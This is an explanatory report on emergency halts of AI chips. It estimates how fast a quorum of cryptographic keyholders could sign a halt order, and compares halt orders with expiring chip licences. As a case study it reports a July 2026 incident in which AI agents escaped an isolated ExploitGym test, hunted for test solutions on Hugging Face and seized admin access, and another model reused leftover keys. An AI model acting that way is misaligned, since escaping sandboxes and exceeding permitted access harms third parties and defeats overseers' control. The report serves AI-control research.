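# How quickly a group of keyholders can authorize an emergency halt of AI chips

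## What a chip halt needs: a mechanism, keys and a quorum

An emergency halt of AI chips is a proposed safety measure that would let some authority remotely stop the specialised processors used for advanced AI systems. Proposals differ on who that authority should be. In some, no single government or company can give the order. Instead, several independent parties each hold a cryptographic key, and the chips stop only when enough of them have signed. This rule guards against theft and abuse, but it slows the halt because the signers must first learn of the danger, agree that it warrants a halt and get to their keys.

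Nobody has measured how long keyholders would take to authorize an emergency halt of AI chips, and there is no public record of anyone halting chips this way. Any estimate therefore has to rely on published chip designs, probability, cryptographic practice and groups that sign emergency orders in other fields. The closest such groups are those that can freeze blockchain systems, which are ledgers that many computers keep jointly, mostly to record cryptocurrency holdings.

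### How a chip checks a signature

An AI accelerator is a processor for the very large matrix multiplications that make up most of the work of training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), and developers of advanced models use many thousands of them at once. The operator of a data centre can easily stop its own machines. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, September 2026), Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, who calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but thinks a global one almost impossible. Controls inside the chip are meant for cases where the operator refuses to cooperate, or where smugglers have moved the chips to an unknown location.

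These controls use public-key cryptography. A computer generates a pair of matching numbers, a private key and a public key. The holder of the private key can use it to compute a digital signature for any message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made for that exact message with the matching private key, but the public key is of no practical help in producing a signature. A chip can therefore carry the public key in its circuits without keeping it secret, and act only on messages that pass the check. Phones use the same method to reject software updates that did not come from the maker.

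Anyone who holds the private key, and nobody else, can thus write messages that the chip will accept. The check doesn't establish who signed or why, so someone who steals the key can produce valid signatures.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a circuit-level design for such a mechanism. Thousands of small "security blocks" sit among the chip's ordinary logic. Each one does a simple but essential job, such as sending packets of data left or right, and works only while it has a positive "usage allowance". To increase the allowance, the block generates a long random number, called a nonce, and sends it (probably through the chip's owner) to whoever can authorize use. The authorizer signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce, so no one can reuse an old licence. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer hardwired into the circuit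 and, if the signature is genuine, raises the allowance by a set amount. Each authorized operation lowers the allowance by one, and the block stops working when it reaches zero. The allowance is also zero whenever the chip powers on.

The hardware for this is small. Petrie estimates that each block needs under 40,000 transistors and that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic they control. The chip stores only the public key, so taking it apart would reveal no secret that helps forge a licence.

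Petrie's blocks need a licence that expires, because no one can reliably deliver an "off" message to a chip that is shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place. The alternative is a halt order, a signed command for a running chip to stop. In an emergency, the signers would have to do different things under the two schemes, but the chip would check their signatures in the same way. Licences could be very short. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall a signal that every data-centre chip would have to receive once a minute to keep operating.

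### Keyholders, quorums and signing devices

If one private key controls a large share of the world's accelerators, whoever holds it has a great deal of power. Cryptographers have a standard way to divide that power among *n* keyholders, each a person or an institution that controls one signing key or one share of a key. An order is valid when any *m* of them approve it. Such a group is called an *m*-of-*n* quorum, and *m* is the threshold.

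In a 5-of-7 quorum, any five of the seven keyholders can authorize a halt, which makes 21 possible groups. The keyholders might be the AI regulators of four countries, an international agency, a university institute and a chipmaker. Someone who stole four of their keys still could not authorize a halt. The order can go through if two keyholders are asleep, ill or opposed, but not if three are missing or refuse. Those three form a blocking set, the smallest group whose absence or refusal prevents any signature. In an *m*-of-*n* quorum, a blocking set always has *n* − *m* + 1 members, here 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.

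A chip can enforce the five-of-seven rule in two ways. It can store all seven public keys and count valid signatures, which is called multisignature. Or it can store a single public key while the keyholders jointly compute one signature from their separate shares of the private key, so that the complete private key never exists in any one place. This is called a threshold signature. It requires no change to a circuit designed for a single signer, because the chip still checks one signature against one key.

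Keyholders would normally keep their keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and signs with it on command but never reveals it. Banks have long used HSMs to protect payment systems. A hacker who breaks into the keyholder's computer cannot copy the key out of the module, but may still get it to sign something if they can send it commands. The module's location also affects how quickly a keyholder can sign. A regulator who is at a conference cannot sign with a module that is in an office safe.

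### Why several signers, and what they cost

Petrie argues for a quorum because the authorization key could be stolen. A thief could issue unlimited valid licences, and the thousands of security blocks would offer no protection because they would accept every one. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys, storing the keys in hardware security modules (HSMs) behind strong physical access controls, and using separate keys for separate batches of chips so that one theft does not compromise them all.

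If someone destroyed every copy of the keys, no one could issue licences and the chips would permanently stop working, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. With a single signer, each backup reduces the risk of losing the key but gives a thief another copy to steal. A quorum eases this tradeoff because the group can still sign after losing some of its keys (two in the 5-of-7 example).

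Stolen keys would let a thief keep chips running that should stop in Petrie's scheme, or stop chips that should run in a scheme with halt orders. The second case is an unauthorized halt, a term that also covers halts obtained by deceiving keyholders or by collusion among them. Such a halt could do real damage. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post against mandatory off-switches, lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the uses of its GPUs. A halt confined to the large clusters that train and run advanced AI would spare most of these, but hospitals and public services increasingly rent computing from the same data centres.

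A second reason to require several signers is that others may not trust the legitimate keyholder. In *'Kill switch'*, a November 2026 column in an Indian newspaper, Sharma imagines a country whose defence system shuts down because export rules require the foreign chipmaker to disable it. The scenario is speculative, and the column cites no real case. Still, a government that buys foreign accelerators has reason to consider it, and would find a halt mechanism easier to accept if no foreign government could use it alone. A quorum provides this assurance only if the keyholders are independent. If five of the seven answer to the same government, the threshold still protects against thieves but does not restrain that government.

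One official with one key can sign as soon as they decide, but a 5-of-7 quorum has to wait for its fifth signer. Before signing, each keyholder must receive the request, check that it is genuine, judge the case and get to a signing device. Judging the case may be slow. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 briefing by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists what anyone ordering a shutdown may have to find out: where the incident originates, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to contact them. At least five keyholders need to be satisfied with the answers. Nitzberg's remark to Hall that "there are people involved" applies even more to a quorum, whose members may have to decide on incomplete information. Vermeer doubts that the incentives favour using a switch at all,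 because a shutdown hurts competitiveness and disrupts operations. A chipmaker or cloud company that held a key would feel those effects directly, which is an argument against giving such firms enough keys to block a halt.

### Shared control in the chip proposals

Published chip designs allow for quorums but do not specify how one would work in an emergency. Petrie recommends several signers to protect against key theft but does not say how many. The paper treats how authorization decisions are made as out of scope, though it mentions domestic regulators or the member countries of an international agreement as possible authorizers.

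*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) goes further on who might share control. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, commissioned the report. It proposes putting each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor", which everything going to and from the chip must pass through. The guarantee processor can enforce rules, such as a limit on the computing power used to train any one model. Anyone from the chip's owner "up to a quorum of states" could have the power to write and update those rules. For example, a chip could require the approval of several states before it takes part in a large new training run.

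Control over the rules is a wider power than a halt, since states that hold it can change what the chips permit as well as whether they run. The two also differ when keyholders cannot be reached. A training run that needs their approval does not start, which is inconvenient but safe, whereas chips that need their order to halt keep computing.

The proposal also includes a routine that could serve as a slow stop. Guarantee processors could block their chips unless they install a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and the rule-makers could shorten the interval if necessary. The enclosure may also respond to tampering by permanently disabling the chip, but the designers keep that response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Any remote halt would therefore have to go through the rules, and so through whoever can sign changes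 to them.

None of this hardware is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty proposed mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and counts enforcement built into the hardware among the least mature. Both designs depend on chip-level metering, which is rated "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that the mechanisms would need another 4 years to spread widely enough to matter, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Petrie's blocks are redundant but exposed across the surface of the chip, whereas the enclosure is easier to harden but creates a single point of failure.

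### Where things stand in late 2026

No deployed accelerator is publicly known to accept a remote halt order of the kind these proposals describe, whether from a quorum or otherwise. The evidence for this is not strong, and part of it is the word of the largest manufacturer, Nvidia, which states that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* (Mujtaba) reported that the company again dismissed claims of a kill switch when it introduced software that reports the location and condition of its data-centre GPUs. Nvidia described the software as read-only, unable to change a GPU's configuration or operation. In December 2026, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026), Nvidia began requiring cloud operators outside the United States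 to run this verification software, so that restricted countries cannot quietly obtain the chips. Knowing where a chip is would help anyone who wanted to halt it, but reporting its location does not stop it from running.

Nvidia's statements cover only its own products. Sharma adds that there is no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel acknowledging that it had remotely disabled commercial chips over an export violation, and that manufacturers disclose little on the subject. Both observations are consistent with a hidden ability to disable chips, but a switch known only to the manufacturer would have one keyholder, not a quorum.

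Most existing emergency stops belong to single organisations. In September 2026, Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that there is "no actual red button" for AI. It also described the procedure OpenAI set up after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. A monitoring system alerts staff, who must pause the suspicious activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The procedure works quickly because one company owns the monitor, employs the responders and controls the systems they would pause.

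Bills before the US Congress also give the decision to a single authority. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the company operating a dangerous AI system to slow it or shut it down. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence first, but would not need either to sign the order. The order would go to the company, not to any chip, and defying it would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

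## What time to signature measures, and the deadline it must meet

Time to signature is how long a quorum takes to authorize a halt, measured from the first request to the keyholders until a valid *m*-of-*n* signature exists.

### When the clock starts and stops

Time to signature starts when someone sends the first request, and it includes any time the request sits unread, for example on a silenced phone. If the requester has to replace a faulty order with a corrected one, the time still counts from the original request.

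Time to signature is measured until there is a signature that the chips would accept. A keyholder's approval by phone does not count as signing. With a multisignature, the measurement ends when the *m*th keyholder signs. With a threshold signature, it ends slightly later, once a computer has combined *m* partial signatures into one.

Because any *m* keyholders are enough, the time to signature is the time the *m*th-fastest keyholder takes to sign. Suppose all seven keyholders in a 5-of-7 quorum receive a request at once and take 20, 25, 35, 50, 70, 180 and 480 minutes to sign. The group has its signature after 70 minutes. The two slowest keyholders don't delay it, so the average of 123 minutes is irrelevant. This assumes that the keyholders work in parallel. If each one waited for the previous one to finish, the five fastest would need 200 minutes in total.

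Average signing time is also misleading because it leaves out failed attempts. If a group signs nine requests in 40 minutes each and never completes the tenth, its average is still 40 minutes. The share of requests signed before the deadline is more useful, with failures counted as misses.

Time to signature covers eight stages. The minutes in this table are invented to show how two hours might be divided among those stages for the fifth keyholder in a 5-of-7 quorum.

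| Stage | What happens | Example (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert sent | The requester sends the proposed order and the evidence | 5 |
| Keyholder reached | The keyholder notices the alert and acknowledges it | 20 |
| Requester's identity confirmed | The keyholder checks through another channel that the request is genuine | 5 |
| Evidence read | The keyholder works out what has happened and which chips are involved | 25 |
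| Decision made | The keyholder decides, perhaps after consulting lawyers or superiors | 20 |
| Device reached | The keyholder gets to the HSM or other signing device | 30 |
| Signature produced | The keyholder checks the order on the device and signs | 3 |
| Signatures combined | A computer collects the approvals into a valid signature | 2 |
| Total | | 110 |

Some stages can overlap. A keyholder who reads the evidence in a taxi on the way to the device saves 25 minutes and signs after 85 minutes.

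Groups that sign emergency orders on blockchains already follow a similar sequence. *Emergency Pause Runbook*, by Patka, Arone and colleagues, gives a model procedure for signers who must stop a program under attack. The guide comes from the Security Alliance, a group of security specialists in the cryptocurrency industry. In the first 30 minutes, the team pages the signers, confirms that the threat is real and prepares the order. Each signer then completes a short list of checks, signs, and posts a running count so that everyone can see how many signatures are missing.

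Threshold DAO is a decentralised organisation whose nine-member committee controls several multisignatures. In its draft procedure for urgent matters, one member suggests using both Discord and Telegram to confirm that the person who reports a bug is genuine and that nobody has taken over their account.

### Detection before, delivery after

Signing is only one part of the response to an emergency. The whole response time is

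*R* = *D* + *S* + *L*

where *D* is detection, *S* is time to signature and *L* is delivery. Detection runs from the start of the harmful activity to the first request, so it includes noticing the activity, tracing it to particular chips and deciding to ask for a halt. Delivery runs from the moment the signature exists until the chips stop. Feldgoise and colleagues would have those who order a shutdown also ask how they will verify that it worked, and that check comes later still.

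Whether the quorum is the bottleneck depends on how long the other two steps take. If an automatic monitor sends a request five minutes after trouble starts, the keyholders take two hours to sign, and the chips stop five minutes after receiving a valid order, signing takes up 120 of the 130 minutes, or 92%. Halving the signing time would nearly halve the response time. If tracing the activity takes eight days, the same two hours are about 1% of the response time, and even instant signatures would hardly help.

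If a harm becomes irreversible *H* hours after the activity starts, the keyholders have at most *H* − *D* − *L* hours to sign. If that number is negative, no quorum could sign in time, however well organised.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, provides real figures for this calculation. OpenAI's technical report gives a timeline in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), often exact to the minute. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. They broke out through a service that supplied them with software packages, inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the test, and went looking for them.

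At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, a Hugging Face production machine opened a file that the agents had crafted and returned confidential configuration data. By 05:04 the agents had posted live credentials on a message board they had improvised for themselves. At 16:07 they ran their first command on a Hugging Face machine. Less than 13 hours later they had administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). The intrusion continued until 13 July.

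Identifying the source took much longer. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by autonomous agents, but the company did not know which model had powered them, or even whether it was commercial or free for anybody to download. The company had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and estimated that this cut days of work to hours. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its data was safe.

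OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, almost 188 hours after the first command on Hugging Face's machines, but staff still had no reason to connect it with the breach. They made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI hostname in its own investigation. Earlier contact between the two security teams might have shortened the search, though OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face noticed the name.

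A halt signed two hours after Hugging Face's disclosure would have come three days too late to stop the breach. The keyholders also would not have known whose model was responsible, so they would have had to stop every large operator's chips or guess which ones to stop. OpenAI could have named the chips, but it did not yet know that it needed to. An outside quorum is of little use when the operator has not noticed the problem, unless someone else can trace the activity.

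Speed might have mattered more on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own network. A signature two hours after the 12:03 alert would have come at 14:03, 40 minutes before the agents stole access tokens. They then read 956 stored secrets, and by 15:59 they controlled an underlying machine. OpenAI began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. But the alert concerned unusual requests to an identity service, and staff linked it to ExploitGym only later. If keyholders had waited for the evidence that persuaded OpenAI's staff to act, their two hours would have started closer to 17:37 than to noon.

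There were earlier chances to prevent the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The attack on Hugging Face began 14 days later, so a quorum that took 48 hours to sign would have been fast enough. But someone would have had to ask the quorum to sign, and its members would probably have relied on the same staff's assessment. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

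Delivery was slow too. OpenAI reported that all workloads of the responsible model family were shut down by 23 July. It stopped training and inference (running the trained model) for the model and its derivatives on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family. The urgent part was over by then, so these dates do not measure how fast OpenAI could have moved. But even with full control of its own machines, OpenAI took more than a week after tracing the attack to find every running copy.

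Stopping the chips would also have left some of the damage in place. The agents had installed a script on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new commands every five seconds. Halting the model would have stopped the commands but left the script installed. On 19 July a different internal OpenAI model found signing-key material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. A halt order naming only the first model's chips would not have stopped the second model.

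### Deriving a deadline

The deadline for a signature depends on which harm the halt is meant to prevent. The next table compares halts that take effect two hours and 24 hours after the agents' first command on a Hugging Face machine. This generously assumes that someone requested a halt at once, named the right chips and could deliver the order instantly.

| Agents' step | Time after first command | Halt after 2 hours | Halt after 24 hours |
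|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest cloud credentials from several machines | 1 h 51 min | Too late | Too late |
| Find a private key to the code repositories | 3 h 25 min | In time | Too late |
| Extract a key to the company's private network | 4 h 11 min | In time | Too late |
| Gain administrative access across several clusters | Under 13 h | In time | Too late |
| Download source code through the private network | 32 h 43 min | In time | In time |

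Detection, signing and delivery together had to take no more than 13 hours to prevent the administrative access. If delivery took one hour and signing two, detection could take up to ten. If signing took 24 hours, the halt would have come too late even with instant detection. Responders would have had another eleven and a half hours if someone had recognised the leak when the first configuration data got out at 04:38.

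At their average rate, the agents would take about 325 more actions during a two-hour signing period. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives Hugging Face's later count as 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or about 163 an hour.

Human criminals can be faster at the start of an attack. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. For criminal intrusions in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls this a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. Salivio (2026) reports in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* that in one case the intruders began copying data out within four minutes.

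No group of people who must read evidence and reach a signing device could reliably act before an average breakout. Even with instant detection and delivery, a group that took two hours to sign would finish 91 minutes after the breakout. But breakout is only the first move to a second machine, and much of the damage in the Hugging Face attack came hours after the agents' first command. A quorum is therefore better suited to limiting later spread, and automatic controls have to contain the attack during the first half hour. The CrowdStrike figures describe people attacking ordinary companies, so they are weak evidence about how quickly an AI system would spread between data centres.

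Two hours is a sensible working deadline for an emergency that moves as fast as the July attack. It rules out procedures that allow a day, but leaves keyholders time to check what they are signing. Other emergencies allow much longer. If a prohibited training run would take 90 days, a halt that took two days to sign would let through about 2% of the computation. The deadline is hardest to meet when a system is already spreading. Expiring licences change the problem, because chips then stop if nobody signs.

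### What emergency signers promise

*Planning & Classification* (Patka, Arone and colleagues), another part of the Security Alliance guide, sets blockchain signing groups a target of 24 to 48 hours for routine orders, 2 to 12 hours for time-sensitive ones and under two hours for emergencies. Its example of an emergency freeze uses a 2-of-4 quorum, compared with 4-of-7 for routine changes to a system's settings. A 5-of-7 chip quorum would have to collect two and a half times as many signatures as that freeze to meet the same two-hour target.

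In the runbook, Patka and colleagues treat two hours as an example that each group should adapt. Their suggested alert asks signers to respond within two hours. If the group misses the threshold by then, it should contact backup signers and record why it failed. The two-hour target covers nearly the same interval as time to signature, from the alert to the last necessary approval.

*Multisig SOP*, a procedure by a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports the Ethereum blockchain, is much slower. Each signer must be ready to review and approve an order within 24 hours in an emergency and within 48 hours otherwise. These limits apply to individuals, so a group could finish well before them, as soon as the *m*th-fastest member has signed. But a group that took the full time allowed would comply with the procedure and still miss every step in the Hugging Face table except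 the last.

Threshold DAO's draft lists 12, 24 and 48 hours as possible deadlines for acting on an urgent matter, with the choice still to be decided. It also requires members to acknowledge an alert within two hours and say whether they are available to sign. That limit ends at the second of the eight stages, so it is not comparable with the Security Alliance's two hours, which run until the final signature. In an attack like July's, even the 12-hour option would leave only one hour for detection and delivery combined.

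The draft's rota also puts too few members on call to meet one of its signing thresholds. Threshold DAO plans to have four members on call each week, but pausing one of its programs takes six of the nine, so at least two signers would have to be off duty. According to the draft, someone is always awake because members live in different parts of the world, but one member alone can only pass on the alert.

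All of these figures are targets, and none of the documents reports how long signers took in practice. The 5 hours and 34 minutes between OpenAI's alert and its first action was measured, but it covers one company's investigation and involved no quorum. Practice sessions could supply better evidence. *Multisig SOP* requires signers to rehearse every quarter if they sign less often than that, and the organisers would need to record only when they sent the request and when each signature arrived. Real emergencies could provide the same data. For the freeze on the Arbitrum blockchain in April 2026, the relevant interval is from the first request to the signers until the last approval they needed, which can be much shorter than the time between the theft and the freeze.

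## An order to stop or a licence that runs out

How quickly keyholders sign determines how quickly chips stop only if stopping them requires signatures. With a halt order, the chips run until five of the seven keyholders sign. With an expiring licence, the chips need five signatures on each renewal to keep running, and they stop when the last licence runs out. Both schemes can use the same keys and the same 5-of-7 rule, but if too few keyholders sign, a halt order leaves the chips running and an expiring licence eventually stops them.

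### Getting a halt order to the chip

A halt order needs very little signing, because five keyholders approve one short message that can go to a million chips. The message has to name the chips that should stop. It also needs a serial number that rises with each order. Otherwise, anyone who kept an old order could resend it months later and stop the same chips.

An owner who wants to keep computing can block an order to stop by unplugging the network cable or filtering out the message, and nothing on the chip would show that it had been sent. Petrie and colleagues conclude, in a footnote to their guarantee-processor design, that refusing to renew a licence is the only reliable way to shut a chip down remotely, because the owner "ultimately controls what information reaches" the device.

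How much this matters depends on the owner. A cooperative operator will pass the order on, or stop the machines without any special circuit. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on AI systems in use, describes an off-switch with several stages, in which a provider slows a customer's access, suspends it, retires a model or closes the whole platform. It finds that Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each already offer parts of this. Those steps act on accounts and models, so they can't stop a chip that smugglers have moved to an unknown building, and an operator who refuses to cooperate won't take them.

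### Petrie's two designs

An expiring licence avoids the delivery problem because the chip stops unless its licence is renewed. An owner who disconnects the chip from the network also blocks its renewals. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, compares a chip's operating licence to the product key that unlocks paid software, and notes that some companies already sell hardware on these terms.

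*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a chipmaker could deliver as an update to firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs a chip. Each licence is a small signed file containing a chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence that contains its identity number, has a valid signature and has a higher licence number than any it has used. It records the licence number in memory that the owner cannot easily alter and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

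Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. On a chip that runs two billion cycles a second, that is 500,000 seconds, or just under six days of use.

Firmware was attractive because it could be developed quickly. Petrie thought a first version might take three months to write and a more robust one six, partly because the Nvidia H100 appeared to have the necessary security features already. But the chipmaker would still hold a key for signing firmware, and anyone who can sign new firmware can sign a version that ignores licences. A quorum of regulators would therefore depend on the chipmaker's security as well as its own.

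The firmware version also has trouble with short licences. To stop owners from reusing a licence, Petrie would record each one by permanently altering a bit of memory, and guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of such bits to spare. If each licence used up one bit, 100 bits would allow an average of one licence every 18 days over a five-year life. Petrie would make each licence larger, which helps the memory last but makes an emergency halt slower.

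The 2025 design has thousands of security blocks and uses a random nonce instead of a licence number, so it needs no record of old licences. At each renewal the chip collects a 128-bit nonce from every block, about 10 kilobytes in total. The owner sends the nonces to the authorizer and brings back a signed licence for each. A block stops working when its allowance reaches zero, and the computation then gives faulty results because the rest of the chip relies on that block.

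The owner gains nothing by altering these messages, since a changed licence fails the signature check. The owner also can't stockpile licences, because in the 2025 design each one works only with the nonce it was signed for. The 2024 version did allow stockpiling, and Petrie suggested that regulators demand proof that a chip had used its earlier licences before they issued more.

Each new licence adds to the allowance a block already has, so an owner who requests renewals faster than the chip uses them could accumulate weeks of running time. The signers therefore have to ration licences. Otherwise, the chips could keep running for a month after the signers refuse to sign in an emergency.

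### Three refusals are enough

Petrie suggests that each licence might need approval from two-thirds of the approved regulators. With seven regulators, that rounds up to five, the same 5-of-7 rule as before. The table shows the effect of this threshold under each scheme.

| | Halt order | Expiring licence |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures needed to stop the chips | 5 | None |
| Refusals needed to stop the chips | Refusals cannot stop them | 3 |
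| Three keyholders cannot be reached | Chips cannot be stopped | Chips stop when their allowance runs out |
| A thief steals five keys | The thief can stop the chips | The thief can keep the chips running |
| Someone destroys three keys | Nobody can order a halt | Nobody can renew, so the chips stop |

It takes three of the seven keyholders to block a halt order or a licence. Refusing to sign a halt order keeps the chips running, while refusing to sign licences stops them when their current ones run out. One keyholder can't block either, because the other six can supply the five signatures.

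This makes a halt faster to authorize. In the earlier example, a halt order had to wait 70 minutes for the fifth keyholder, but the third had responded after 35. If all seven had wanted to stop the chips by withholding renewals, no renewal could have succeeded after 35 minutes. The chips could still have run until they used up their existing allowance, and a renewal in the first half hour would have given them a new one.

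Licences also make a halt easier to abuse. Three keyholders who collude, or three governments that fall out with the rest, could shut down every chip in the scheme by refusing to sign new licences. Ansari regards sovereignty as the main obstacle to remote disablement, since many states would not accept a switch that gives one party leverage over them. Requiring a quorum spreads that leverage, but under licences a group smaller than the signing threshold can still halt the chips. If all seven governments had to sign each licence, any one of them could do so.

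The group could compensate by setting a lower threshold for renewals. If three of seven signatures were enough to renew, five keyholders would have to refuse before the chips stopped. But three keyholders, or a thief with three keys, could then keep the chips running against the wishes of the other four.

A halt order is proof that five keyholders approved a halt, but refusing to sign a licence leaves no record. Petrie and colleagues point out that it is technically harder to prove that nobody issued a licence than to prove that somebody did. Three keyholders who stop signing know only that they themselves have not signed. If a thief had copied five keys, the chips might go on receiving licences while those three believed they had shut the chips down.

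Selective refusal is also harder in the 2025 design. The 2024 firmware licences each specify a chip, so keyholders could refuse one data centre and renew the others. A random nonce does not identify the chip that produced it. An owner with both approved and suspect chips could submit nonces from the suspect chips as if they came from the approved ones, unless each request had to include proof of the chip's identity. A cap on licences per owner would limit this, because each licence diverted to a suspect chip would leave an approved chip without one.

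### How long the chips keep running

Once a blocking set stops signing, a busy chip keeps working until its current licence is used up. Suppose each licence covers a period *T* of continuous work and the chip gets a new one only when the old one runs out. If the signing stops at a random moment, the chip can keep working for *T*/2 on average and *T* at most.

The table assumes that expiry times are spread evenly and that the refusal takes effect at once. Its last column uses Petrie's 2025 assumption of a million chips with 1,000 security blocks each.

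| Licence period | Average wait | Longest wait | Chips stopped within two hours | Licences per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | All | 278,000 |
| 4 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | 50% | 69,000 |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 17% | 23,000 |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 8% | 12,000 |
| 3 days | 36 hours | 3 days | 3% | 3,900 |

With a four-hour licence period, chips stop within the two-hour deadline on average, but half of them miss it. Only a period of two hours or less stops every chip in time, and the keyholders' decision has to fit into the same two hours. A one-hour period leaves them an hour to decide.

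Chips would stop one by one as their licences expired. A large training run, which uses thousands of chips in step, would probably fail or slow down well before the last chip stopped. But operators can run many separate copies of a trained model on small groups of chips, and the last copies could keep answering requests for nearly the full licence period.

The allowance counts operations, so these waiting times apply only to chips that work continuously. A chip working at a tenth of its capacity would take five days to use up a 12-hour allowance. An owner could also run half the chips for 12 hours while the rest sat idle, then swap them. The chips would have to stay switched on, because a block's allowance returns to zero when it is powered on. Refusing licences therefore limits the remaining computation more reliably than it limits how long the chips can keep running. This is more useful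 against a forbidden training run, which needs an enormous amount of computation, than against a system breaking into other people's computers, which may need only a little.

A chip could measure time instead. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists several quantities that a licence might limit, including elapsed time, hours of operation, electricity and data sent to memory. A licence limited by elapsed time would expire on schedule even if the chip were idle, but the chip would need a clock that its owner could not stop or slow down. Petrie preferred clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track time in use most closely.

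The published designs could not guarantee a halt within a few hours. Petrie's calculation assumes two licences a day for each block, which means a wait of up to 12 hours. The same paper recommends licences that last for days, so that owners have time after a network failure to restore contact by satellite or by carrying storage devices to the chips. A backup type of block that uses no cryptography would have monthly licences, because each licence reveals part of a stored secret and more frequent ones would use it up too soon. A chip with several types of block would stop when the first type ran out, so the monthly blocks would extend the wait, to as much as a month, only if an attacker had defeated all the others.

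Licences that last for days are short enough for some purposes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes licensing in its plan for a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a set size, and a few extra days matter little in a run that takes months. But in the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents had administrative access across several clusters less than 13 hours after their first command. Refusing to renew 24-hour licences from the moment of that command would still have left the average busy chip running for 12 hours.

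### Two billion licences a day

A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day, need two billion licences daily, or about 23,000 a second. Over five years that comes to 3.65 trillion. Petrie gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of a multiplication error, but two nonces will almost never match at either figure. If each licence needed contributions from five keyholders, together they would produce about 116,000 signatures or partial signatures a second.

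Signing in batches would cut this down. The authorizer could use a Merkle tree, a standard construction, to combine a billion nonces into one short fingerprint and sign that once. It would then send each block the 30 or so intermediate values needed to confirm that the block's nonce was included. The blocks would need extra circuitry that Petrie's design does not include. Five people could then approve a whole round of renewals with five signatures, though they could not inspect what they were approving. With hourly licences, five people would still have to sign 24 times a day, including at night, an average of 17 signatures a day per keyholder.

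In practice, machines would have to sign the licences, applying rules that the keyholders had agreed on, such as which owners may have licences and how many. There are two ways to arrange this, and a halt works differently in each.

One option is for each keyholder to run its own automatic signer, which approves every request that meets the rules until the keyholder turns it off. Three keyholders who turned theirs off would block all renewals. With the response times above and hourly licences, the last busy chip would stop within 95 minutes of the request, 35 for the third keyholder to act and up to 60 for the licences to run out. This meets the two-hour deadline, provided that no chip has a reserve. This arrangement also lets any three keyholders stop every chip on short notice.

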